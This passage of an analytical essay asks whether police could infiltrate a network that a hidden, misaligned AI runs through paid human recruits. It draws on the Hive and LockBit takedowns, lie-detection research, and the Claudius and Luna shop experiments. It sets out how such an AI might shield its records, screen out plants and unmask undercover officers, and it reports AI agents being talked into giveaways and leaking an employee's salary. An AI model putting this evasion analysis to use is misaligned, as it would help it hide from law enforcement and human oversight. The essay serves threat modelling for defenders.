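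A plant could also have done nothing for months without standing out. National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* counts 194 affiliates up to February 2024. Of these, 46 never built an attack, and as many as 114 never received a ransom. (The National Crime Agency, or NCA, is Britain's police agency for serious and organised crime.)

### Six months inside Hive

Hive began extorting money in June 2021 and attacked more than 1,500 organisations in over 80 countries. In late July 2022 the FBI got into its network, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Department of Justice Disrupts Hive Ransomware Variant* (2023). The Record's *We hacked the hackers* (2023) quotes the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, describing "clandestine, persistent access" to Hive's control panel. Agents could see whom the affiliates were attacking and copy the decryption keys. Nextgov's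 *Justice 'Hacked the Hackers' of Hive Ransomware, Stopping $130M in Demands* (2023) reports that over the next six months they gave more than 300 keys to organisations under attack and more than 1,000 to earlier victims.

The secret held even though the FBI was helping about a dozen organisations under attack each week. This was probably partly because a gang sees little when a victim uses a key it hasn't bought. The victim just stops replying, as one with good backups would. Many victims never reply anyway. LockBit's affiliates built more than 7,000 attacks between June 2022 and February 2024, but the NCA found only about 2,110 victims who had negotiated at all. The FBI also left Hive's servers running and announced nothing until it was ready to seize them. The British Army had far less freedom to use Stakeknife's warnings than the FBI had to use Hive's keys, because acting on the warnings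 could expose him.

The Justice Department said the keys had saved victims from paying $130 million. Hive demanded that amount, but some victims would have bargained or refused, so the true saving was probably smaller. The figure is still more reliable than the Army's estimate of the lives Stakeknife saved, because Hive had already locked these victims' files.

On the night of January 25, 2023, the FBI moved against Hive's servers, with help from German and Dutch police. Security researchers noticed the next morning that a police notice had replaced the leak site, according to TechTarget's *FBI hacked into Hive ransomware gang, disrupted operations*. Engadget reported that the FBI had not announced any arrests. (A later section considers how long authorities should watch before they act.)

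### Operation Cronos

LockBit was responsible for about a quarter of ransomware attacks in the year before its takedown, according to the National Crime Agency's *Operation Cronos*. The NCA ran the investigation of that name with the FBI and police from several other countries. On the evening of February 19, 2024, several of LockBit's sites stopped working. An hour later, Trend Micro saw them come back with a notice that the NCA controlled them.

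The National Crime Agency's *International investigation disrupts the world's most harmful cyber crime group* reports that police took the gang's control panel, leak site and source code, as well as the servers behind Stealbit, a tool that affiliates used to copy victims' data. Police also took down 28 of the affiliates' servers, froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts and arrested two people, in Poland and Ukraine. They had over 1,000 decryption keys at first and more than 2,500 by May.

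The police then used LockBit's sites to contact its members. Affiliates who tried to log in to the panel saw a message that greeted them by user name, according to TechRadar's *LockBit registered nearly 200 "affiliates" over the past two years*. The police claimed to have their chats, the details of their victims and the amounts they had extorted. According to *LockBit disrupted by law enforcement*, the message told affiliates to thank LockBitSupp, the administrator, and "their flawed infrastructure", and said the police might be in touch very soon.

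The police kept LockBit's design on the leak site, including a countdown timer of the kind LockBit was known for. They posted new material every day for a week, then took the site down. The material included a list of affiliates and, according to WatchGuard, pictures of pages that only administrators and affiliates had been able to see.

LockBitSupp had offered $10 million to anyone who could reveal his identity. On May 7, 2024, Britain, the United States and Australia identified him as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, and imposed sanctions on him. The United States also offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction.

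The NCA also used the captured records to show that LockBit had lied. After an affiliate attacked a children's hospital in December 2022, LockBitSupp apologised and claimed to have expelled him, but the affiliate stayed until the takedown and built 127 more attacks. LockBit had also not routinely deleted stolen data when victims paid. Even the affiliates hadn't known this, according to *Did LockBit really delete your data if you paid them?* (2024).

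### How far LockBit fell

The NCA reported that by May 2024, LockBit had only 69 active affiliates and its average number of monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73%. The remaining attackers seemed less skilled.

Some of the 194 affiliates had probably left before the police arrived, so the drop to 69 overstates the operation's effect. The 194 were everyone who had used the platform over about two years, while the 69 were active in a period of less than three months. The fall in British attacks is better evidence that the operation worked because it is based on monthly averages, although the NCA was judging its own operation.

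Payment records from a source other than the police support this. Castaño and colleagues cite figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, showing that LockBit's revenue fell by almost 80% after the operation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) also cites Chainalysis, reporting that the average ransom LockBit's affiliates obtained fell from about $30,000 in 2024 to about $5,000 in 2025.

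### Why the platform was worth more than a plant

An infiltrator among LockBit's affiliates would have seen only his own victims and chats, and 20 infiltrators would have covered about a tenth of the 194 accounts. The panel gave the NCA every user name, every negotiation, the addresses that received payments and a record of which affiliate had attacked which victim. The chats also showed which affiliates were working together, something many affiliates can't have known.

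Someone planted in the gang would also have had to attack a real organisation to get a decryption key. The FBI collected more than 1,300 of Hive's keys without locking anyone's files.

The records remained useful long after the platform was gone. In October 2024, authorities identified the affiliate "Beverley" as Aleksandr Ryzhenkov, a member of the Russian gang Evil Corp. He had built more than 60 attacks and tried to extort at least $100 million, according to SecurityWeek. CyberInsider's *New crackdown on LockBit ransomware results in multiple arrests* attributes that month's identifications mostly to data from the February operation. But having a user name doesn't mean police can arrest the user, especially if the user lives in Russia.

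Plants could still be useful against a platform, because an affiliate's login would let police examine the panel from the inside and perhaps find a weakness in it. The NCA didn't explain in its announcements how it had got in.

### LockBit's second leak and its return

LockBit was running a leak site again within nine days. On February 29 it removed Fulton County, Georgia, from its list of victims and claimed that the county had paid. Officials denied it. Security experts thought LockBit was bluffing and had lost most of the stolen data in the takedown, according to Krebs on Security.

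In early May 2025 an unknown hacker, who claimed to come from Prague, published the database behind the new control panel. It covered December 18, 2024 to April 29, 2025. Castaño and colleagues found 75 users in it, of whom LockBit had labelled 62 "newbie" and only five "verified". The panel stored passwords as readable text, a remarkable lapse for a gang that police had already broken into once. LockBit had prepared 2,338 Bitcoin addresses to receive entry fees, and 12 of them had received any money. (Some applicants may have paid in Monero, a currency that is harder to trace.)

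LockBit's main brand dropped out of the ten most active gangs in 2025, according to Techzine's *2025 was a new record year for ransomware*. In December it listed more than 110 victims under the name LockBit 5.0, but LeMagIT's *Ransomware : comment LockBit met en scène son retour* (2026) found that only 48 were new. LockBit's comeback looked more real between January and March 2026, when it accounted for 163 of the 2,122 victims that gangs listed worldwide, or 7.7%, according to figures from the security company Check Point in ITWeb's *Q1 2026 ransomware report* (2026).

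LockBit has since become quieter. It listed 26 and 33 victims in two consecutive weeks of June, but only four to ten a week from early August, according to IntelFusions' *LockBit leads a four-fold jump in Dutch leak-site listings* (2026). These are the gang's own claims, and it has a history of padding its lists. Even so, it has survived. SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026) wrongly describes it as a gang that operated until 2024.

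### Distrust or arrests?

SC Media's explanation is that police damaged LockBit by breaking its affiliates' trust, which is more plausible than arrests or the loss of servers. Arrests can't account for much of the damage, because police announced only two on the day of the takedown, American prosecutors had two more people in custody, and Khoroshev was still at large when the NCA reported the 73% fall. The loss of servers doesn't explain it either, because LockBit replaced its leak site in days and was still doing badly in May.

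It is harder to tell whether affiliates stopped trusting LockBit or feared that the police knew who they were, because a message that greets a criminal by his user name would have both effects. Sanctions may also have mattered, since paying a sanctioned person can be illegal and some victims would have refused for that reason.

Judging by their user names, at least seven of the 194 old affiliates were using the new panel in 2025. That small number fits the idea that LockBit had lost their trust, but affiliates whose user names the police had published had good reason to choose new ones, so the real number could be much higher. The lost-trust explanation also fits poorly with what happened after the 2025 leak, which humiliated LockBit and exposed its members a second time. Within a year, the gang was listing more than 50 victims a month.

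*What To Do Against Ransomware?*, by Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, is the best attempt at a wider comparison. It covers 29 interventions against ransomware gangs up to March 2024, including arrests, sanctions and takedowns. Of the 17 gangs that had a working leak site at the time, seven stopped, eight carried on and two changed their names. Gangs stopped most often after police took down the leak site, though nine of the 13 police officers, prosecutors and security experts whom the researchers interviewed had thought such takedowns mainly symbolic.

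Seventeen gangs is a small sample, and some might have stopped anyway. The same paper cites an estimate that the average ransomware strain lasted only 70 days in 2022. But police tended to choose gangs that had lasted longer than most, so coincidence is unlikely to explain all seven.

Affiliates who leave one gang can join another. One affiliate in LockBit's leaked chats had moved from a rival, RansomHub, and brought a victim's data with him. Ransomware attacks worldwide rose by 50% in 2025, to 7,874, while LockBit was at its weakest. CyberPeace Institute's *Ransomware Follow the Threat Actor* (2025) concludes that the operations against LockBit and another gang, BlackCat, had limited overall impact. The security consultancy S-RM (2025) thinks the benefits are mostly short-term but points out that a gang attacks fewer people while it rebuilds.

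Gangs also learn from these operations. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* reports that gangs have begun to vet affiliates more strictly and move to decentralised messaging, partly because they fear infiltration. When LockBit affiliates locked the files of two Russian-speaking victims, the gang's administrator blamed an infiltrator. He may have believed it, or he may have wanted an excuse for a decryption key that failed. Either way, a gang whose members had never met now had the same kind of suspicion that led the American Communist Party to expel a loyal member.

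### What would an AI have that police could capture?

LockBit's affiliates needed a panel to get software and negotiate with victims. An AI's recruits might need only a message and a payment. The AI could keep its records on a machine that no recruit logged in to, so police who planted someone among the recruits would have no panel to examine for weaknesses. If the AI hired hackers, or several people who had to share files, it would probably need something closer to LockBit's platform, and every recruit's login would give police a possible way in.

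Encryption would only partly protect the records, because the AI has to read them in order to work. Police who secretly controlled the machine it ran on could read them too, much as the FBI read Hive's keys. Spreading the records over several machines would limit what one seizure revealed. A capable AI would presumably not store passwords as readable text, though LockBit's core group, professionals with years of experience, did so even after a disaster that should have taught them better.

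Sowing distrust would probably work less well against an AI that paid for small errands. An affiliate has to trust the gang to honour its promises and keep his name secret, so LockBit kept its brand through every setback, which gave the police a reputation to attack. A worker whose $25 is already in escrow trusts the marketplace rather than the employer, who can use a new name for every job. An AI would need a reputation only with people who took serious risks for a promise of later payment, such as an employee with access to a particular building.

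If police did scare an AI's recruits away, they would have less reason to worry about where the recruits went next than with LockBit's affiliates, who could take their skills to Qilin, the most active gang of 2025. Someone who had been photographing buildings for an AI would most likely go back to ordinary errands.

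## Would an AI recruiter screen out plants better or worse than a human one?

Police who couldn't get an AI's records would have to rely on plants, whom the AI would first have to accept. The Base screened applicants with a questionnaire and a group call, and still admitted an FBI officer and a newspaper reporter in the same summer. An AI could question many more applicants than The Base did, but the published evidence suggests that it would be about as bad as a person at telling from their answers who was lying. Whether it screened better or worse overall would depend on other things, such as how much it remembered and how easily people could manipulate it.

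### How well people and programs detect lies

People correctly tell lies from truths about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of deception judgments*, pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 people made these judgements in real time, with no training or special aids. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, so they leaned towards believing what they heard.

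Experience doesn't seem to make people much better at detecting lies. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which professionals who routinely assess credibility also did poorly, though they were confident in their ability. This fits the case of the German officers who awarded the Iron Cross to an agent the Allies controlled.

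Programs have done better, at least in research settings. Loconte and colleagues searched 25 years of work on programs that judge honesty from words alone, finding 289 reports. They pooled the results of 3,653 models, which were right 74.4% of the time when half the statements were lies. However, people are right about 70% of the time if they score each statement by hand for features that tend to mark true accounts. Because such different methods reach similar accuracy, the researchers suspect the limit is 70–75%.

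Large language models haven't raised that ceiling. In the pooled results, they did 1.2 percentage points worse than simple statistical models, perhaps because researchers mostly asked them for a verdict without training them for the task. Smaller language models trained to detect lies did 3.5 points better than the simple models. Only 12 of the reports tested large language models, and the search for reports ended in March 2025, so newer models could be better.

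A later test gives little sign of that. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) gave 700 statements to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The statements included hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. Across 39,200 judgements, the models were right 54.6% of the time, almost exactly the human figure. They judged statements true 58.3% of the time. If half the statements were lies, as the researchers intended, the models recognised about 63% of truths and 46% of lies, which is also close to the human split.

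Markowitz and Levine tested whether expertise would help by instructing the models to follow one of seven theories of deception. In half the runs, they also supplied passages from the research behind the theory. The passages did not improve accuracy, which was 54.5% with them and 54.6% without. The choice of theory mainly changed how suspicious the models were. They called 32% of statements true under one theory and 88% under another, while accuracy ranged from 51% to 59%. An AI recruiter instructed to be more suspicious would probably reject more plants, but it would also reject more genuine applicants, as James Angleton did at the CIA.

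### Would these figures hold for plants?

The 74.4% probably overstates how accurate an AI recruiter could be. Most of the models behind that figure learned from statements already labelled as true or false. A recruiter would have few such examples, because it learns that a recruit was a plant only when something exposes him. Its records would also list any plants it hadn't caught as genuine recruits.

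The models also lose accuracy on unfamiliar material. Loconte and colleagues estimate a drop of up to 4.7 points when a model is tested on a different dataset, and they cite cases where a model that could detect false opinions failed completely on false intentions. About 42% of the reports they examined used fake reviews. An infiltrator lies about whom he works for and what he intends to do, which is very different from making up a hotel stay.

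A plant may also tell very few lies. Scott Payne, the FBI officer, got into The Base while staying close to the truth. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) tested a similar kind of deception. Participants argued for a statement and reported whether they believed it, and an argument counted as deceptive if its writer didn't believe the statement. A deceptive argument could therefore be factually correct. Programs that had done well on other datasets fell to near chance on these arguments. The large language models labelled most of them truthful, and bigger models had the same bias.

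The writers in that study had little to lose, whereas a plant among violent people might be frightened enough to give himself away. But Velutharambath and colleagues note that fear shows more in face-to-face encounters than in writing. If a plant's messages contain no reliable sign of deception, even a more capable model won't find one. The AI recruiter would have to check what he says against information from outside the conversation.

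### 1,000 applicants, 50 of them plants

Suppose the AI tests everyone in the first section's invented pool of 1,000 applicants, 50 of them plants, and then picks 20 recruits at random from those who pass. If the test is 74.4% accurate for both plants and genuine applicants, it misses about 13 of the 50 plants and correctly passes about 707 of the 950 genuine applicants. Plants then make up about 1.8% of those who pass, so the chance of at least one plant among the 20 recruits is about 30%.

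| Test | Plants who pass | Genuine applicants rejected | Chance of at least one plant among 20 recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0% | 64% |
| Human judges (47% of lies, 61% of truths) | 27 | 39% | 59% |
| Language models at 54.6% | 23 | 45% | 58% |
| Trained programs at 74.4% | 13 | 26% | 30% |

A recruiter that used language models the way Markowitz and Levine tested them would turn away nearly half of its genuine applicants and barely reduce the risk. The trained programs would roughly halve the risk. To get it below 5%, the test would have to be right about 95% of the time for both genuine applicants and plants.

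Most of the people a test rejects would be genuine. At 74.4% accuracy, the AI would turn away about 37 plants and 243 genuine applicants, so only 13% of its rejections would be plants. This happens because plants are rare, and programs handle rare lies badly. When 90% of the statements were of one kind, the models in Loconte's review averaged 83.6% accuracy, while always guessing the common kind would have scored 90%. Similarly, a recruiter who accepted everyone would judge about 95% of these applicants correctly. The AI might still prefer to test them, since accepting a plant could harm it far more than losing a genuine applicant.

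### When plants use a language model too

The table assumes that plants write their own answers. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people and a language model could disguise lies. The study used true and invented personal stories, and a program that classified such stories correctly 78% of the time. People recruited online and Meta's Llama 3.3 were each asked to rewrite a story so that the program's classification changed but the story's meaning did not. They had up to ten attempts, and after each one they saw the new classification and the program's confidence in it.

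Llama made 90.6% of the invented stories look true to the program, compared with 52.7% for people. It made only 4.2% of the true stories look invented, compared with 52.2% for people. The researchers think people changed the specific features that mark lies, while Llama made the same broad changes for both tasks, and those changes happened to make text look truthful.

The 90.6% figure is higher than a plant could expect, because no recruiter would give him a score after each answer. Llama succeeded with 53.8% of the invented stories on its first attempt, and that result applies to only one program and to stories that the program had already classified correctly with high confidence. Llama still succeeded with 35.4% when the researchers asked it only to reword the story and didn't mention lying. An applicant who used a language model just to tidy up his English might therefore beat the test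 by accident.

These results would undo most of the benefit in the table. At 74.4%, the test would catch 37 of the 50 plants. If 53.8% of those 37 got through after rewriting their answers, 33 plants would pass in total, and the chance of at least one among 20 recruits would rise from 30% to about 60%. If 90.6% got through, the chance would be about 72%, which is higher than with no test at all, because the AI would still be rejecting a quarter of its genuine applicants. If genuine applicants also used language models, more of them would probably pass, but the AI would learn very little about anyone from the test.

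### Mulligan's proposals and his warning

Thomas Mulligan, a RAND researcher who worked for the CIA from 2008 to 2014, expects AI to help both the people who vet spies and the people who fool the vetters. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) is about human intelligence services, but an AI recruiter would have access to many of the same tools.

Mulligan's first proposal concerns walk-ins, people who turn up unannounced and offer to spy. Some of the best agents began this way, but most walk-ins are disturbed, invent their information or work for the other side. Mulligan suggests letting an AI officer handle the first contact, so that no human officer has to meet a dangerous stranger. He thinks current technology can help identify some problem cases. Although he supports AI vetting, he doesn't claim that it can catch a well-prepared plant today, only that AI may be able to identify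 false volunteers sent by an opponent as it improves.

Mulligan also points to a 2025 system by Yuan and colleagues that reportedly distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy, using facial movements, gaze and head position. In the example, a test that accurate would let one plant pass, and the chance of having a plant among 20 recruits would be about 2%. But the accuracy figure comes from a laboratory, and Mulligan expects worse results in the field. Markowitz and Levine mention a survey in which deception researchers had a low opinion of the theory that liars' faces give them away. The system also requires a view of the applicant's face, and much of the recruiting described in earlier sections took place in text.

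He would also use drones to check that agents work where they claim to and meet the people they say they meet. This would have helped the CIA with Aleksandr Zhomov, whose story the agency could hardly check. An AI in hiding would find this harder, since it would need someone to launch the drone. That person could also be a plant if the AI hired them from the same pool of strangers.

Mulligan warns about fabricators, who sell invented information. Few people have the imagination to keep up a false story for months, Mulligan writes, but a language model can supply the backstory and an endless series of reports to go with it. It can also produce convincing photographs and documents, which until recently a fabricator usually needed an intelligence agency's help to make.

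This changes less for the police than for ordinary cheats, because the police could already forge documents. Someone offered $25 to photograph a building could now generate the picture at home. An AI recruiter would then have to deal with many applicants who were neither plants nor honest workers, and if it investigated every false report as possible infiltration, it would mostly find people who hadn't wanted to leave the house. (The next section considers whether a false identity can survive a recruiter who searches everything online.)

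### What an AI could do that a human recruiter can't

An AI could interview everyone. At half an hour each, interviewing the 1,000 applicants would take a person about three months of full-time work, but an AI could do it in one afternoon. After a test that is 74.4% accurate, it would also have about 720 people left for 20 places, so it could reject anyone who seemed even slightly doubtful. This is probably its biggest advantage over a human recruiter when anybody can do the job. The advantage is much smaller when the AI needs an employee with a badge to a particular building, because there may be only one applicant.

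An AI could in principle also remember every answer and compare it with what the same person said months earlier, or with what other applicants said. That would make it more likely than a human recruiter to catch an infiltrator who forgot a false detail they had given. The reporter Ryan Thorpe worried about making that mistake when he applied to The Base.

Real AI agents have had much worse memories than this argument assumes. In 2026 the start-up Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, $100,000 to open a shop in San Francisco. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), Luna advertised for staff on Indeed, interviewed applicants by video and hired two of them. It didn't tell them at the start that their boss would be an AI. According to Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San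 Francisco Store*, Luna wrote an attendance policy but lost track of it for months, while one employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. It recommended dismissing the worker only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy.

An AI would also have no career to protect, unlike the CIA officers who didn't want to doubt their own agents. But Luna was still lenient with its staff. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that Luna approved every request for time off, including some that forced the shop to close, and responded to 27 late arrivals with phrases like "no worries". It also posted an employee's salary in a channel other staff could read. A recruiter that made that kind of mistake could reveal other recruits to a plant, even while trying to keep them apart.

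As far as anyone knows, nobody at the shop was an infiltrator, and a misaligned AI might well be more capable than Luna. But the experiment is the closest public example of an AI hiring and managing strangers, and it doesn't suggest that an AI boss would naturally be vigilant.

An AI could not meet its applicants in person. Mulligan argues that people should trust electronic messages less because AI makes them so easy to fake. A face-to-face meeting may not make lies much easier to spot, but it lets a recruiter search an applicant for a recorder or see whether he came alone. The Base met Thorpe in person, though, and he still passed.

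### How customers manipulated an AI shopkeeper

The best evidence that people can talk an AI agent into things comes from an earlier shop. In 2025 Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small self-service shop in its San Francisco office. Employees persuaded the agent, nicknamed Claudius, to give them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. When someone pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the staff discount, Claudius said it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

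Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which newer models and better tools made the shop more profitable, but people could still deceive Claudius, the AI running it. An employee claimed that a whole section of the company had voted for a particular name for the shop's new AI chief executive. Claudius accepted this without any evidence and, after some further confusion, announced that a member of staff had been elected to run the business.

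In another incident, an employee told Claudius that people were taking items without paying. Claudius had no way to check this, but it asked the employee to become its security officer and began to negotiate an hourly wage. Another employee had to point out that it had no authority to hire anyone. The IRA's unit for finding informants had an informant in it, and a recruiter who gave the security job to whoever reported a leak would make it very easy for the police to place an informant in the same role.

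Forged documents also worked. Anthropic let the Wall Street Journal's newsroom test the shop, and the newspaper's article, which To Vima republished, describes how a reporter showed Claudius an official-looking PDF about the company's legal status and fake minutes of a board meeting. According to the minutes, the board had suspended the AI chief executive's powers and stopped all for-profit sales. After some back and forth with Claudius, the chief executive gave in, and everything in the shop became free.

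These agents were better at refusing forbidden requests. Claudius turned down orders for sensitive items and wouldn't explain how to make harmful substances. When about 25 journalists tried to trick a newer purchasing agent in 2026, it refused to buy firearms, marijuana or even edible insects, according to Fortune (2026). But a plant only needs the AI to believe an ordinary claim about who he is, which doesn't require asking for anything forbidden, and Claudius was weakest against such claims.

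It is unclear how far this would apply to a misaligned AI. Anthropic suspects that Claudius gave in so easily because its training had taught it to be helpful, and the company hadn't added any special defences. An AI hiding from its developers would have more reason to be suspicious, and might be a later model that is harder to fool. But it would probably have had similar training before it went wrong. Anthropic also found that Claudius improved when it had to follow a fixed procedure, such as checking prices before making an offer. This suggests an AI could become reliable about what it had been told to check but remain gullible about everything else.

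Claudius's long conversations may have contributed to the failure at the Journal. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and Anthropic and Andon Labs said Claudius's might have filled up. An AI that ran a network for months would accumulate far more text than one running a shop, so the many conversations that help it recruit could also make it easier to confuse.

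### One mistake in every copy

Anthropic had hoped that the AI chief executive would make Claudius stricter. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic says the chief executive shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model.

An AI recruiter that interviewed thousands of people would presumably use many copies of one model, which would tend to make the same mistakes, and this would weaken any attempt to check its own decisions. Suppose two interviewers are each 74.4% accurate, and the recruiter rejects anyone who fails either interview. If their mistakes are independent, only about 3 of the 50 plants pass both, and the chance of at least one plant among 20 recruits falls from 30% to 12%. If both interviewers make exactly the same mistakes,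 13 plants still pass and the chance stays at 30%. Two copies of a model wouldn't always agree, since the same question can produce slightly different answers, but most of that variation is random and adds no information about the applicant.

A plant who convinces one copy of a model has probably found an answer that would convince the other copies. People differ in what they have seen and whom they dislike, so a plant who convinces one human recruiter can still fail with the next. Human organisations do share some mistakes, though. Many people in the CIA, for example, assumed that the KGB would never use a staff officer as bait.

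If the authorities worked out which model the AI recruiter was using, and that model was publicly available, their officers could practise on a copy until they passed, which they couldn't do with a human recruiter. They could then give the same story, with different names, to everyone they sent. The AI might detect the similarities, though, so the stories would need some variety. (A later section covers whether the authorities could send automated applicants in large numbers.)

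This is the main reason to expect an AI to screen worse than a human organisation of the same size, and it matters most when the authorities are determined and patient. If the police sent one unprepared officer, the AI's ability to question everyone and reject all doubtful cases might matter more. An AI that learned to recognise one kind of plant could also warn every copy at once, so corrections would spread as quickly as mistakes. But it would first have to find out that it had hired one, which might not happen until the police made arrests.

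## Can a false identity survive a recruiter who can search everything?

A recruiter who can't detect lies in an applicant's answers can still look for evidence that the applicant exists. This used to be slow, so an undercover officer with good documents could pass most checks. Now a program can search for a name or a face in seconds. The change hurts undercover officers more than informants, who have real pasts. But an AI in hiding would have access to much less information than the governments and cartels in most warnings about the problem.

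### What used to support a false identity

Invented identities used to work because a suspicious person had few places to check, and an agency could prepare most of them in advance. It would supply a passport or driving licence in the false name, rent a flat or an office, and have someone at a company confirm by phone that the officer worked there. Intelligence services call the invented life story a legend and the work of supporting it backstopping.

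Records that the agency didn't prepare and can't easily remove can now expose an officer's false identity. An old friend's holiday photographs may show the officer's face next to a real name. Clearview AI, a company that sells face recognition, claims to have 70 billion images from the public internet, according to FOX 9's *Federal agents used facial recognition tech to compile protestor photos*. When US agents used its system to search for a protester in Minnesota, they got photographs going back more than a decade. Stolen databases can be just as revealing. In 2014 hackers whom American officials linked to the Chinese government began stealing the records of nearly 22 million current and former civil servants, including fingerprints and security clearance files.

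Keeping officers off the internet can also make them look suspicious. The Strategist's *How digital identities challenge traditional espionage* (2025) says a simple search reveals the lack of an online profile, and The Cipher Brief describes having no social media presence at all as a possible red flag. Scott Payne had a smaller version of this problem when he prepared to join The Base, because his new Facebook account had no friends until a colleague noticed.

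### The cartel and the FBI official

The fullest public account of the threat to police is *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025), by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG). It covers what the FBI calls ubiquitous technical surveillance, the widespread collection and analysis of data to connect people to things, events or places. The data come from cameras, phones and other devices, payments, travel records, and online activity such as advertising data. Even records without names can identify people. In 2015 research cited in the audit, data from four card purchases identified the cardholder 90% of the time. Some officials at the FBI and its partner agencies called the threat "existential".

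The auditors' main example dates from 2018, when the FBI was working on the case against the drug trafficker known as El Chapo. Someone connected to his cartel told an FBI agent that the cartel had hired a hacker, who watched the American embassy in Mexico City and picked out an FBI official. The hacker obtained the official's call records and phone location. According to the FBI, the hacker also used the city's cameras to follow the official and identify the people they met. The agent said the cartel used this information to intimidate, and sometimes kill, potential sources and witnesses.

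No false identity failed in this case. The official was an assistant legal attaché, an openly acknowledged post, and the people who suffered were contacts with real names and pasts. The same is true of a 2011 case that the cybersecurity scholar Susan Landau describes in *The FBI's Dangerous Failure to Adapt to the Digital Age* (2025). Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, got access to phone companies' records in Beirut and used call patterns to find a group of CIA informants. Both cases show how contact with a handler can expose an informant, but they don't show how often a search reveals that an officer's past is invented.

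### How prepared was the FBI?

The auditors warned the FBI in December 2022 that its response was "disjointed and inconsistent". The next month, FBI Director Christopher Wray classed the surveillance as a top-level risk, and a team of senior officials from across the bureau set out to list each division's weaknesses. When the auditors asked for the result, they received a single page of general points, including whether existing training was sufficient. The bureau's counterintelligence division had already produced a much more detailed study of how surveillance could affect a typical case, but the office leading the team hadn't heard of it until the auditors mentioned it.

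Every FBI employee must take a 45-minute course on the subject every two years, which Landau calls "woefully inadequate". Longer courses are optional and have few places. In its reply to the auditors, the FBI said that two requests to the Justice Department for money to expand these courses had failed.

The FBI also said the single page was only an outline. It later gave the auditors a spreadsheet matching every weakness in the earlier study to a planned action or an accepted risk. The spreadsheet satisfied the auditors, but the plan was still a draft. The audit mostly covered 2018 to January 2024, so the bureau may be better prepared now. The audit is good evidence that the FBI planned poorly, but weak evidence about how often undercover work fails, because DOJ OIG published no count of officers or informants exposed by surveillance and blacked out much of the report.

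Smaller forces are probably no better off. MS-ISAC, a body that helps American state and local governments with cybersecurity, responded to the audit with *Countering Ubiquitous Technical Surveillance* (2025), which covers threats to police from social media, online databases and their own radios.

### What changes when searching is cheap

In a newspaper column reproduced in Station HYPO's *How the spy game will work when there's no place to hide* (2025), David Ignatius argues that technology has shattered both cover, which hides who spies are, and tradecraft, which hides what they do. Mulligan, the former CIA officer, is less gloomy. He thinks the main change is that AI can automatically search huge amounts of data, nearly all of it innocent, for a few signs of spying. Until now this took so much labour that security services could rarely do it well.

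Mulligan concludes that cover will matter more. In any city, many people drop paper cups on the ground every day, and occasionally one of them is a spy leaving a message. A security service can't investigate every cup, but it can investigate every cup that a suspected officer drops. An officer stays hidden among millions of people until their cover fails, after which the service may examine their every movement. Mulligan recalls a CIA instructor who sold the names of trainees to Moscow. The agency could manage the damage then, but Mulligan thinks a similar betrayal could now be catastrophic.

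*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) measured how cheaply an AI agent can identify people from their online posts. The study used 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and asked an agent with web search to identify the person. It named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, at $1 to $4 per user. The researchers think a skilled investigator could use the same clues, so the agent's advantage is its lower cost.

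At that price, an AI recruiter could check 1,000 applicants for between $1,000 and $4,000. Its results would probably be worse, though, because people who link to their own LinkedIn profiles aren't trying to hide. In a second test, the agent tried to identify 33 scientists from partly redacted interview transcripts. The researchers checked the matches themselves and judged nine to be correct.

Easy searching also creates a dilemma for officers. Payne and the reporter Ryan Thorpe both got into The Base by staying close to the truth, but every true detail about an officer's past is also a clue to their real name. An officer who invents more is harder to trace but more likely to slip up.

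A recruiter could go further and reject anyone it couldn't identify, but it would lose many genuine recruits. The agent gave no answer for 86 of the 338 Hacker News users (25%), all of whom were real people with public profiles. In the previous section's invented pool of 1,000 applicants, 50 of them plants, that rate would mean rejecting about 240 of the 950 genuine applicants. The agent gave no answer or refused in 22 of the 33 cases involving scientists, and at that rate the recruiter would reject more than 600. Applicants who give their names would be easier to look up, but people who do $25 errands may well have less public history than scientists.

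### Officers and informants

An informant who uses their own name doesn't need to invent a background. Dan Chappel, for example, could have passed any search, because what he told the Wolverine Watchmen about himself was true. A background check can confirm someone's identity, but it can't show whether they have since begun talking to the authorities.

Suppose that 25 of the 50 plants in the example are undercover officers and 25 are informants using their own names. Even a search that caught every officer and never rejected a genuine applicant would leave 25 plants among 975 people. The chance of at least one plant among 20 recruits would fall from 64% to about 41%. If all 50 plants were officers, the chance would fall to zero. Authorities who expect a recruiter to search thoroughly should therefore rely more on people who are already inside or who could join honestly.

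This advantage is greatest where the AI would probably check most carefully. If it needs someone with a badge to a particular building, it can look up whether the applicant works there. An officer would need the employer's help and perhaps months in the job to pass that check, whereas a real employee who has gone to the police would pass immediately.

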